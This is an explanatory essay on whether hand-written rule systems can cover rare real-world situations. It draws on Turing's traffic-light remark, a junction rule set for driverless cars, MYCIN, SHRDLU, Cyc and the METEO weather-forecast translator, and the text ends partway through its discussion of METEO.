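# Can hand-written rules cover the long tail of real situations, and does a constrained environment make it possible?

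## What rules, edge cases and coverage are

A rule-based program makes decisions by following conditions and actions that people wrote, rather than patterns extracted from data. The people who write the rules have to foresee the situations in which the program will act. Since the 1950s, people have disagreed about whether anyone can do that outside a narrow, controlled setting. Some argue that the open world will always produce situations that no set of rules covers. Others argue that a bounded setting, such as a railway or perhaps the road network, has few enough kinds of situation for rules to cover them.

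In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing wrote that it appears impossible to make rules of conduct for every eventuality, "even those arising from traffic lights". A person might follow the rule of stopping at a red light and going at a green one, but a fault could turn both on together. Turing suggested that it is perhaps safest to stop, but that this decision may well lead to some further difficulty later.

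### Six rules for a junction

*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, by Davis and King, traces the usual format for such programs to the logician Emil Post, who proposed it in 1943 as a general method of computation. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. A rule "fires" when its condition holds and the program carries out its action. The program also needs an order of priority for when several conditions hold at once, and a default for when none does.

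Here is a small rule set for a car approaching a junction. The program checks the rules from the top, applies only the first one whose condition holds, and starts again a fraction of a second later.

1. If something is in the car's path, stop short of it.
2. If the red light is on, stop at the line.
3. If the amber light is on, stop at the line.
4. If the green light is on and the car must cross the path of an oncoming vehicle, give way.
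5. If the green light is on, go.
6. If none of these conditions holds, stop at the line.

In the first case, a car is going straight ahead at an ordinary green light, and the road is clear. The conditions of Rules 1 to 4 are not met, Rule 5 applies, and the car goes.

In Turing's fault, red and green are on together, so Rules 2 and 5 both apply and conflict. Rule 2 comes first in the order, so the car stops. Turing's further difficulty arises a minute later, when the fault persists. Rule 2 fires on every pass, and the car stays at the line until an engineer repairs the light, because nobody wrote a condition about how long a light has been red.

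In the last case the light is red and a police officer at the kerb is waving traffic through. A human driver would go, but Rule 2 fires and the car stops. The default doesn't apply, because it fires only when no condition holds, and Rule 2's condition does. This is a silent failure, because the program's log shows the same thing as for a correct stop at a red light, with no error message or request for help. Here the failure causes some delay and honking. But if the light were green and the officer were holding traffic back for an ambulance, Rule 5 would send the car into the junction.

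A dead light is easier to detect. If a power failure turns the lights off, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025, none of the conditions about lights is true, so Rule 6, the default, fires. The program can at least report that this happened.

### Four kinds of failure

No rule supplies the action needed in the officer example, so a rule is missing. In the double light example, two rules conflict, and the order of priority happened to resolve the conflict.

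Rule 3 is wrong. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, five metres from the line when the light turns amber, cannot stop at the line. Under Rule 3 it brakes hard and comes to rest in the junction. The rule's author foresaw this situation but chose a bad action for it.

A correct rule can also receive a wrong observation. If low sun on the camera makes the sensors report green when the light is red, Rule 5 fires, as it should for a green light. A better camera might prevent this error, but more rules about green lights would not. A crash that follows a misread light is therefore weak evidence about whether a rulebook can be complete.

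By the early 1980s, engineers were looking for some of these faults systematically. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental treatments. The checker gathered all the rules that set the same quantity, such as the dose of one drug. It then tabulated every combination of values for their conditions and marked those where no rule applied or two rules conflicted. ONCOCIN tried its default rules last, so a default that differed from an ordinary rule did not count as a conflict. In one example, three conditions with two values each gave eight combinations. Two had no rule, and in another, two rules gave different doses. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker suggested missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

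The same method works on the junction. The six rules use five yes-or-no conditions: something in the path, red, amber, green, and an oncoming vehicle to cross. These make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Rule 1 takes 16, Rule 2 takes 8, Rule 3 takes 4, Rules 4 and 5 take one each, and the default takes the remaining 2. Every combination has an action, so the checker would find nothing missing.

The table still omits the officer because it combines only conditions that some rule already mentions, and no rule mentions officers. Checking its rows can't reveal that it needs another column. Suwa and colleagues write that logic can detect missing rules "if it is possible to enumerate all circumstances" in which the program must decide. Testing can't fully replace that check, since they also note that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors. Their list of faults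 doesn't cover the misread light, because every value in ONCOCIN was certain, unlike the readings from a car's camera.

### Edge cases, the long tail and coverage

A system is brittle if it works well on the inputs its designers foresaw and fails badly just outside them, often with no sign that anything is wrong. The junction rules are brittle because one person at the kerb is enough to make them fail.

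An edge case is a situation that a system's designers did not provide for, or that its training data barely contained. It can be ordinary to people. Most drivers have followed an officer's signals and would consider it unremarkable, but it is an edge case for these six rules.

The long tail consists of the kinds of situation that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. Suppose a thousand kinds of odd situation each occur once in a million junction crossings, so that together they occur once in a thousand crossings. A car that crosses a hundred junctions a day then meets one about every ten days, and a fleet of a thousand such cars meets a hundred a day. A perfect rule for one kind removes only a thousandth of these encounters, so halving them takes five hundred rules.

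Coverage is the share of encountered situations that a system handles correctly, and the residual is the rest. If $p(s)$ is the share of encounters that are of kind $s$, and $H$ is the set of kinds that the system handles correctly, then coverage is $C = \sum_{s \in H} p(s)$ and the residual is $R = 1 - C$. Coverage depends only on frequency, so a needless wait and a fatal collision weigh the same. A measure of harm would instead sum $p(s)\,h(s)$ over the kinds outside $H$, where $h(s)$ is the expected harm when the system gets $s$ wrong. The two measures can rank the same repairs differently. If officers wave traffic through a red light ten times as often as they hold it back at a green one, fixing the first case adds more coverage, but fixing the second almost certainly prevents more harm.

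Coverage also depends on the fallback, which is what a system does when no rule or prediction fits. The system may stop or call a remote assistant, a person who advises or directs a driverless vehicle from a distance. A stop counts towards coverage only if stopping was the right thing to do. A developer who counted every safe stop as a success would report a much higher figure, even though some of those stops needlessly hold up traffic.

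Coverage depends on both a program and its surroundings. Suppose the junction were inside a walled depot where guards admit only vehicles that obey the lights, nobody directs traffic by hand, and technicians keep the lamps working. Once someone repairs the amber rule, the same six rules may well cover everything that happens there. The depot is an example of a closed environment, where people can list the situations that may occur and keep all others out. An operational design domain is different. It is the stated set of conditions (places, roads, speeds, weather) in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. A company can declare that its cars drive only on dry city streets below 50 kilometres an hour. This keeps the cars off the motorway, but they can still meet a police officer directing traffic by hand.

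### Where the rules sit in a driving system

The junction rules used "the red light is on" as an input. In a real car, establishing facts like this is most of the work of perception, the part of the system that turns camera images and other sensor signals into a description of the lanes, lights, vehicles and people nearby. Prediction estimates where those vehicles and people will go next. The planner then sets the car's path and speed.

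When engineers call a driving system "rule-based" today, they usually mean only that its planner is rule-based. A learned planner instead makes its decisions with a model trained on recorded or simulated driving. Perception in a rule-based system still normally comes from models trained on data, because nobody has managed to write rules that recognize a pedestrian from pixels. The claim that rules can drive a car therefore now means only that rules can choose the car's movements, provided that learned models have described the scene correctly.

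### Turing's reply

Turing brought up the traffic light to answer an argument against thinking machines. As he reconstructed it, the argument had two premises: anyone who lived entirely by a fixed set of rules of conduct would be a mere machine, and nobody has such a set of rules. The conclusion was that people are not machines. Turing agreed that there are no such rules but rejected the inference. Even if everything that lives by such rules is a machine, there may be machines that don't, and people could be among them.

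Turing suspected that the argument seemed stronger than it was because it confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The inference works if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, because Turing accepted that any machine obeys such laws. But the argument must then assume that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, and nobody has searched enough to say so. To show how little a failed search would prove, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

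According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the argument shifts between "ought" and "will" by comparing what people ought to do with what machines will do. If both are compared on what they ought to do, or both on what they will do, no obvious difference between people and computers remains.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted that physical laws govern the human body but objected that these laws are not instructions for processing information. The fact that a brain obeys physics does not show that a programmer can write rules that reproduce what a person does. This seems right, and it limits how far Turing's reply helps anyone who writes rules by hand. It is less of a problem for machines in general, because a trained model runs on fixed arithmetic and so has complete laws of behaviour in something like Turing's sense,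 even though it has no list of precepts that anyone could read.

So an incomplete rulebook does not show that machines cannot act well. Turing also did not suggest that more effort could complete the rulebook. He estimated that sixty workers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might in fifty years write a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He preferred to write a simple program and teach it.

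### The two arguments

The case against hand-written rules runs as follows.

- **A1.** Nobody can list in advance every kind of situation that the open world will produce.
- **A2.** In a situation that its authors did not foresee, a rule-based program acts correctly only by luck.
- **A3.** Such situations are together too frequent, or too harmful, to ignore.
- **A4.** Writing more rules does not reduce them to a tolerable level, because each new rule covers little and may conflict with older ones.
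- **A5.** So hand-written rules are not good enough for the open world.

The case for them, in a bounded setting, runs like this.

- **B1.** In some settings people can list the kinds of situation that occur and keep the rest out.
- **B2.** For every kind on such a list, they can write rules that handle it correctly.
- **B3.** When an unlisted situation slips through, a fallback such as stopping keeps the harm tolerable.
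- **B4.** The road network, or a chosen part of it, is close enough to such a setting.
- **B5.** So hand-written rules are good enough for driving there.

A1 and B1 are compatible, and some early writers accepted both. The philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, whom Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do*, denied that a complete theory of how setting determines a sentence's meaning was possible, but allowed for a limited one that strongly restricted what it represented about the world. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, also in that book, thought that general language understanding was beyond the means of his day, but that practical programs were feasible once someone had fixed the broad context. For driving, the conflict is over B4. Turing's remark about traffic lights counts against it, though his standard was "every eventuality", while the standard in B5 is only good enough,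 and human drivers have no complete rulebook either.

A2 is weaker than it looks, because a broad rule can cover situations its author never imagined. Dreyfus defended something close to A2 for language, arguing that a program that meets a new usage must either treat it as a clear case under its rules or take a blind stab. The officer at the red light fits that description well. But a car following Rule 1 stops short of a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, even if nobody who wrote the rule thought of sofas, because the sofa is still "something in the car's path". A long list of strange things seen on roads shows that there are many situations, but not how far such broad conditions can reach.

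## The case that no rulebook is complete, from machine translation to Cyc

Machine translation was an early and expensive attempt to write rules for an open-ended task. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian into English using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, writes that it raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the problem. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full time. After visiting almost all the major American groups, he concluded in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of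 Languages* (1960) that no machine working alone would match an experienced human translator, "not only in the near future but altogether".

### A box in a pen

Bar-Hillel's main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example is a short children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed, for simplicity, that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader of English picks the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity.

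Grammar doesn't determine which meaning is right, because "pen" is a noun on both readings and the sentence has the same structure. Nearby words aren't enough either. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but the pen is for writing in the first and is an enclosure in the second. A program that looked for words about writing near "pen" would choose the French *plume* both times and be wrong once. The reader relies on knowing that toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Macklovitch (1995) points out that knowing the sizes is not enough, since the reader also has to reason about what follows when one object is inside another.

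Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could put this knowledge into the machine. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he called that requirement "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts, because someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

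This is the weakest step in the argument. The facts about chairs are infinite only if every consequence counts as a separate fact, and a few rules of arithmetic produce all those consequences. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences as a person, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the same circumstances. That was accurate in 1960, but it doesn't prove anything about later programs.

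He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might not contain one. Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he gave an example from physics. In the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", grammar leaves open whether the protons are slow too, but an expert usually knows from the subject. He was holding machine translation to the standard of a qualified human translator, so his conclusion did not depend on such sentences being common. If they occur at all, he reasoned, a person has to check the output.

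Bar-Hillel also explained why early results looked better than they were. Take a Russian sentence of twenty words, many of which have several English renderings. On his assumptions, there are a few tens of thousands of ways to choose one rendering for each word. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each. Only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, so the program seems to have done more than 99 per cent of the work. But a fifth of the words, the hard ones, are still unresolved. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier writers. He thought the last fifth would take many times the effort of the rest, and that a few per cent would remain unsolved whatever anyone did. This is an early version of the claim that writing more rules doesn't shrink the residual to a tolerable size. He had no measurements for it, though,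 and admitted to stating some of his estimates "rather dogmatically".

Some groups proposed to settle for smooth text that was right about 95 per cent of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous, because a fluent sentence gives the reader few hints that it is wrong. He preferred a machine that printed several translations wherever it could not decide and left the choice to a human editor. He thought special dictionaries for one subject were very effective, but he was wary of them too. A Russian word in a chemistry paper almost always has the same English equivalent, so the editor may have no chance to catch an exception. METEO, which translated weather forecasts, later showed how well a rule-based program could work on a narrower subject.

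### A world made of blocks

If the encyclopedia is too long to write, one can limit the program to a smaller world that needs a shorter one. Terry Winograd did this at MIT with SHRDLU, a program he described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). SHRDLU took typed English commands and questions about a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, which a simulated robot arm could move. It combined a full analysis of each sentence's grammar with information about the conversation so far and about the table.

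Within that world the program did well. In a session reproduced in *SHRDLU the Robot*, Winograd asked it to pick up a big red block that had a green cube on top. SHRDLU first moved the cube to the table without being told to. Winograd then asked SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box. The program printed its assumption that "it" meant the taller block, put down the red one, and carried out the command. *Winograd's SHRDLU* records that when he told the program to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it didn't understand which one he meant and moved nothing.

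Resolving ambiguities like these takes knowledge of the world, and Winograd's program could have that knowledge because the blocks world required so little of it. Winograd had put every object on the table himself. If the meaning of a sentence had depended on whether one object fitted inside another, a programmer could have written a rule to compare their stored sizes. The blocks world was a strictly closed environment, since nothing could enter it except through the program.

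Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, recalled that researchers had expected to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger micro-worlds, and that Marvin Minsky of MIT claimed the field would solve the problem within a generation. Dreyfus objected that a small artificial world is not a piece of the real one. He denied that micro-worlds could be built one at a time and joined together, with each staying correct as others were added.

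Suppose a parent tells a child, "Put the blocks away, your grandmother is coming." To obey, the child has to understand something about visits and tidiness, how soon the grandmother will arrive, and whether pushing everything under the sofa counts. Because the visit changes what "put away" requires, a programmer can't just add a grandmother to the list of objects, alongside the pyramids, but has to revise rules that already worked.

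Dreyfus had fierce opponents at MIT. In Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert calls Dreyfus's conclusions banal and complains that people praised his papers because they liked the conclusions, without caring whether the arguments were good. The complaint has some force against the micro-world objection too. The objection gives good reason to doubt that success on a table of blocks will add up to success elsewhere, but it doesn't show that no series of extensions could get there, or give any reason to distrust a program that stays on its table. Someone who accepts it shouldn't infer that a car can handle a city because it can handle an empty test track, but can still let the car run on the track.

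### The conditions nobody writes down

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, similarly found that nobody can list all the preconditions of even a simple action. He named this the qualification problem.

Suppose there is a rule that if a friend has a car, you can get a ride by asking. It fails if the car is at the garage, the tank is empty, the friend has been drinking, or snow has blocked the road. An author can add each of these conditions, but a reader can then think of another. A longer list also makes the rule harder to use, because a program would have to confirm every condition before acting, while people ask for rides without checking any of them. Rule 5 at the junction, which tells the car to go on a green light, has the same gap. It depends on the unstated conditions that the brakes work and that the road beyond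 the junction has not collapsed.

The standard reply is default reasoning, in which a program assumes that things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. Ordinary deduction can't do this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property logicians call monotonicity. Everyday reasoning lacks this property, as McCarthy illustrated in his 1984 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. You learn that McCarthy has a car and conclude that you could ask him for a ride. You drop that conclusion when you learn that the car is at the garage, and return to it when you hear that the car will be ready in half an hour.

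McCarthy had proposed a formal method for this, called circumscription. A small version uses a predicate $\text{Ab}(x)$, meaning that $x$ is abnormal:

$$\text{Bird}(x) \wedge \neg \text{Ab}(x) \rightarrow \text{Flies}(x)$$

$$\text{Penguin}(x) \rightarrow \text{Ab}(x)$$

The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as its information allows. Given only that Tweety is a bird, nothing needs to be abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, Tweety has to be abnormal, and the program withdraws that conclusion. The author can later add ostriches in one line without changing the rule about birds.

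Default reasoning solves part of the problem. The program can act without first confirming an endless list of conditions, and its programmers can add exceptions as they discover them. But the program will make an error whenever an exception they haven't added comes up. McCarthy mentioned birds that have lost certain feathers. Until someone writes a rule for such birds, the program will conclude that they can fly.

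Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the junction program has one default that a red light means stop and another that an officer's wave means go. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, the car can't follow both. Making an exception to either default requires one abnormality, so circumscription in this simple form provides no basis for choosing between them. Under traffic law, the officer's signal takes priority over the light, but a person has to add that priority to the program, and can do so only if they have thought of officers.

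McCarthy noticed that people rely on shared default assumptions. If you build him a bird cage without a top, a judge will let him refuse to pay. But if you include a top and he refuses to pay in full because his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with you, since he should have mentioned the penguin. The convention works because the customer knows about the exception and has a duty to report it. A driverless car approaching a junction usually has nobody to tell it about an exception, so it has to detect the exception with its own sensors.

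By 2015, research on these methods had produced many theories but no general solution. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, listed default assumptions as one of many forms of plausible reasoning, along with reasoning from similar cases, typical cases and missing information. In their view, how to do all of these acceptably well and combine them was still very much an unsolved problem.

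### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's lecture also described what happened when MYCIN, a respected rule-based program, was given a case outside its range. MYCIN was developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Physicians answered its questions about the patient, the symptoms, the laboratory results and the suspected bacteria, and it matched their answers against its rules to recommend antibiotics. On the cases it was meant for, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts on bacterial disease.

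When a user told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were over.

The reason lies in MYCIN's ontology, McCarthy's term for the things its rules could refer to. These included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. The rules went straight from the findings to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient in the meantime. The physicians who supplied the rules had considered such effects, so the program didn't need to consider them within its intended domain. For cholera, however, the rules left out the most important effect, and nothing in MYCIN marked the case as different.

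MYCIN handled another kind of gap better. It contained nothing about the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after the program was complete. When a user entered an unknown bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". The message is crude, but a physician who sees it knows to look elsewhere. With cholera, the program accepted the input and treated the case as routine. A rule about replacing fluids would fix that failure, but the program still could not detect other failures of this kind.

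McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect when they have reached their limits. He still thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, as long as its user had some. Cholera of the intestines was outside MYCIN's scope, and he expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. A questioner at the lecture proposed a stricter standard, that the patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense.

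McCarthy also doubted that condition-action rules were the right form for everyday knowledge. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on the gravel. A rule in a program like MYCIN holds a fact only as a step in one procedure, so an author would have to write the fact again for each use.

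### Cyc

In the same year as the lecture, Doug Lenat began Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), the largest attempt to supply the missing knowledge by hand. He explained its purpose with an imaginary consultation, reprinted in BBVA OpenMind's *Common Sense Knowledge, Crucial for the Success of AI Systems* (2020). In it, a user answers a skin-disease program's questions truthfully, but about a Chevrolet. The car has reddish-brown spots, with no more of them on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. Lenat concluded that expert programs needed general knowledge to fall back on when their specialized knowledge did not apply.

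The original plan for Cyc was to take 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia and encode what they said, together with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Lenat's team expected this to take ten years. The background knowledge was the unusual part, because encyclopedias leave out what everybody knows. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, give two examples: people who die stay dead, and you can't pick something up unless you are near it. Suppose a hospital's records show that a patient died in March and collected a prescription in April. A clerk would see the problem at once, but a program can flag it only if someone has written down that dead people don't collect prescriptions, or has written more general facts from which this follows.

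Cyc's staff wrote these facts in formal logic, which had to express more than links between pairs of things. Lenat told Communications of the ACM that people easily follow five or more layers of belief, desire and expectation, as when one person hopes that another will expect a third to object. He said his team had to adopt more powerful logics in the 1980s to express such sentences. Inference in these logics is slow, so the team also wrote special procedures for it. By 2019 they had more than 1,100, according to Brachman and Levesque.

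Cyc's size depends on the edition. Davis and Marcus report 239,000 concepts and 2,039,000 facts for OpenCyc 4.0, the public version of June 2012, and 500,000 concepts and five million facts for the version that researchers could license. Both versions have between eight and ten facts per concept, and most of the facts in the public version only placed things in categories. An article on BBVA OpenMind quotes a later claim from Cyc's website of more than 25 million assertions. It also cites an unattributed estimate that Cyc cost more than 200 million dollars, which is at best a rough indication.

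Davis and Marcus cite published applications of Cyc to web search, question answering and intelligence analysis, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, had military and medical clients. In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called Cyc the most impressive AI implementation of something like a language of thought.

Davis and Marcus were much less sure what Cyc had achieved. The project published "astonishingly little" in its first fifteen years and not much more afterwards, and by 2015 nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Davis and Marcus could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense rather than special subjects such as medical records or terrorism, and they found few published examples of everyday reasoning. The team seemed to have dropped the goal of encoding the 400 articles early, without announcing it. Conesa and colleagues, who were outside researchers, reported that the licensed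 version was hard to use. It divided its knowledge into more than 20,000 "microtheories", some of them nearly empty, in a hierarchy fifty levels deep in places. Davis and Marcus judged that Cyc had influenced AI research much less than simpler resources such as Wikipedia had.

Lenat did not accept that the approach had failed. He thought most other researchers were still using representations from the 1960s, and he expected future systems to combine formal reasoning with statistical methods. He also stressed that a logical system can show the actual steps behind a conclusion instead of offering a justification after the fact. Yejin Choi, who was building common-sense systems around ordinary language, pointed out that other researchers couldn't easily assess projects like Cyc because they were proprietary. Success with private clients does little to answer this objection, because it gives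 outsiders little to examine.

Brachman and Levesque made a criticism that would hold even if Cyc's knowledge were complete. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge to reach practical goals, which a store of facts alone doesn't provide. Much of what people do, such as an uneventful drive to work, is routine. They need common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine and they have to recall the right knowledge quickly. Brachman and Levesque compare systems like Cyc to calculators, because the user decides which question to ask and when. A driving program could store the fact that police officers direct traffic and still stop at a red light when an officer waves it through, because nothing prompted it to look the fact up.

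*Language models imply world models* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026) suggests that when Lenat died in 2023, people still considered his project chimerical. Bar-Hillel had used the same word for a universal encyclopedia in 1960.

### Impossible, or only expensive?

None of these failures proves that a complete rulebook is impossible. Turing warned that a failed search for laws of behaviour is poor evidence that there are none, and the same applies to a failure to finish writing rules. Cyc is weak evidence in either direction, because outsiders don't know how much of common sense its assertions cover. If the figures for its cost and size are both roughly right, each assertion cost about eight dollars, including the reasoning software. That price is not prohibitive in itself, but nobody knows whether covering common sense would take fifty million assertions or fifty billion.

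Legionnaires' disease illustrates a better argument for impossibility, which is that no author can name a thing that nobody has yet encountered, so even a complete list of named situations will go out of date. But a rule can cover things its author can't name, as the junction rule about "something in the car's path" covers a fallen sofa. The difficulty is choosing how broad to make the rule. Davis and Marcus ask how a program should conclude that a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot and not in the pin. A general rule about pushing sharp objects into other things would also cover nails in wood and spades in soil, but it would be wrong for a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. Separate rules for each material would avoid that error, but there is no obvious limit to how many would be needed. Davis and Marcus found no general solution, which leaves open whether some particular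 domain has broad rules with few harmful exceptions.

Bar-Hillel turned out to be wrong about machines in general. He had claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen", and in 1962 he called hopes for learning machines premature at best. *The Universe of Discourse* describes giving his sentence to Claude, a language model that Anthropic trained on large amounts of text. Claude took "pen" to mean an enclosure because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. The test was informal, and such a famous example was presumably in the training data. Broader evidence comes from a test that researchers built from sentences such as "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", in which changing "feared" to "advocated" changes who "they" are. Leora Morgenstern, one of those researchers, told *Communications of the ACM* that they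 had expected the test to require common sense, but that it did not, because language models could pick up enough from statistical patterns in text. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, argue that such models translate well enough to call Dreyfus's critique into question, at least if one judges by behaviour alone.

This does not vindicate hand-written rules. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, and the models acquire that knowledge, or a working substitute, without anyone writing it down. The blogger egdaylight applied Bar-Hillel's argument to driverless cars and argued against the advice to add a new rule for every corner case. A reader replied that cars' perception already relied largely on learning, and that engineers can add a new example to the training data without making the model larger. Learning doesn't remove brittleness,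 however. Brachman and Levesque, writing before the current generation of models, found that trained systems were brittle, as were the rule-based systems of the 1980s.

The evidence that a complete rulebook would take a great deal of work is stronger than the evidence that it is impossible, and Davis and Marcus explain why the work is so great. A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but texts rarely mention this and the robot will rarely need to know it. Common sense consists largely of such rarely needed facts. Writing down a tenth of them brings much less than a tenth of the benefit, so most of the benefit comes only after a large part of the work is done. In a narrow domain the benefit comes early, as MYCIN's scores suggest.

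Davis and Marcus also list five conditions under which programs can already predict and plan with well-understood methods: events happen one at a time, every change results from an event, each event has a definite outcome, there is a single actor, and the program has all the relevant facts. Researchers know a good deal about relaxing these conditions, but the simple case requires all of them. SHRDLU's table meets all five, but on a street many people act at once, chance plays a part, and a parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car.

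## Where rules worked: weather bulletins, computer orders, laboratory reports and a driverless metro

Nothing outside the program could affect SHRDLU's table of blocks, so its success is weak evidence about rules in everyday use. Better evidence comes from four systems that took their inputs from weather offices, customers' orders, patients' blood tests and moving trains. All four did real work for years within narrow limits that people had to maintain.

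### METEO and the language of forecasts

By 1973 the TAUM group at the Université de Montréal had an experimental program that could translate most kinds of English sentence into acceptable French. Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, recalls that its grammar needed so many rules that no machine could hold the whole program in working memory, and the grammar was still incomplete. The group therefore looked for a more limited kind of English. According to Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, a translator in the government's weather section suggested weather forecasts because they were repetitive and narrow in scope. The resulting program, METEO, went into service in May 1977 and covered all of Canada from June 1978.

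Forecasts are written in what linguists call a sublanguage. Kittredge (1985), in *The Significance of Sublanguage for Automatic Translation*, uses the word for the part of a language that a community with shared knowledge uses to write about one subject, with a consistent grammar of its own. He also cites a stricter definition by the linguist Zellig Harris, a set of sentences closed under some or all of a language's grammatical operations. This means that applying one of those operations to a sentence in the set always gives another sentence in the set. For example, negating "This theorem provides the solution to the boundary value problem", or turning it into a question, gives another sentence in the language of mathematics. Closure in this sense is a property of the grammar, and it doesn't prevent a forecaster from writing something quite different.

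A typical forecast reads "Rain occasionally mixed with sleet today changing to snow this evening." It has no tensed verb, so ordinary English grammar is of little use for analysing it, and the group wrote a new grammar. Nearly every sentence belonged to one of five types, such as wind speeds or maximum and minimum temperatures. Sentences about atmospheric conditions, the most complex type, followed this pattern:

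(atmospheric condition) (modification of the condition) (place) (time)

To translate "Fog along the coast this evening" into French, METEO first looked up each word in its dictionary, which gave a French equivalent, a word class and a semantic class such as precipitation, geographic feature or time interval. Its rules then grouped the words into a condition, a place and a time, of which only the condition was required, and joined the groups into a tree. Further rules put the French words in order and made them agree grammatically.

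Limiting METEO to weather bulletins removed much of the ambiguity behind Bar-Hillel's argument. "High" has many meanings in English, but in a forecast "High near minus 7" refers to a maximum temperature, so METEO's dictionary didn't need the meanings that apply to mountains or prices.

If a word was missing from the dictionary, or no rule fitted the structure, METEO rejected the whole sentence and displayed the English on a translator's screen, rather than guess or translate part of it. Boitet (1986) calls this a "partial system", in contrast to a "total system", which attempts every sentence. Most rejections came from misspellings, bad punctuation or wrong formatting. Many of the rest came from words missing from the dictionary, and the fewest came from unusual grammar. This design was safer than MYCIN's, which treated a cholera case as routine. It worked because the dictionary and grammar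 sharply defined which sentences METEO could handle, and few others could be accepted by mistake.

The published success rates for METEO measure different things. In Thouin's account, the weather section had to translate about 18,000 words a day, of which about 11,000 were in the kinds of forecast that METEO accepted. The rest, including general synopses and ice warnings, went straight to human translators. METEO translated about 80 per cent of its input without help, or about half of the section's total. Church and Hovy (1991) point out in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* that the 80 per cent is the share of input that METEO handled without a translator, not the share it translated correctly.

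*From the Real World to Real Words* (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1985 test in which Macklovitch came closer to measuring correctness. He took 1,257 sentences that a later version, METEO 2, had translated over 24 hours, and compared each with the final text after human revision. 11 per cent differed, not counting errors caused by typing mistakes or omissions in the English. Some of these differences may have been matters of taste, so the share of real mistakes was probably lower.

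Langlais and colleagues also trained statistical translation programs on more than four million sentence pairs from the 2002 and 2003 bulletins. Their best combination differed from the published translation in about 21 per cent of sentences. This figure is only roughly comparable with METEO's 11 per cent, because the test sets were different and people found 77 per cent of a sample of the differing translations acceptable. But on this narrow task, rules from the 1970s and 1980s were competitive with the learned methods of 2005.

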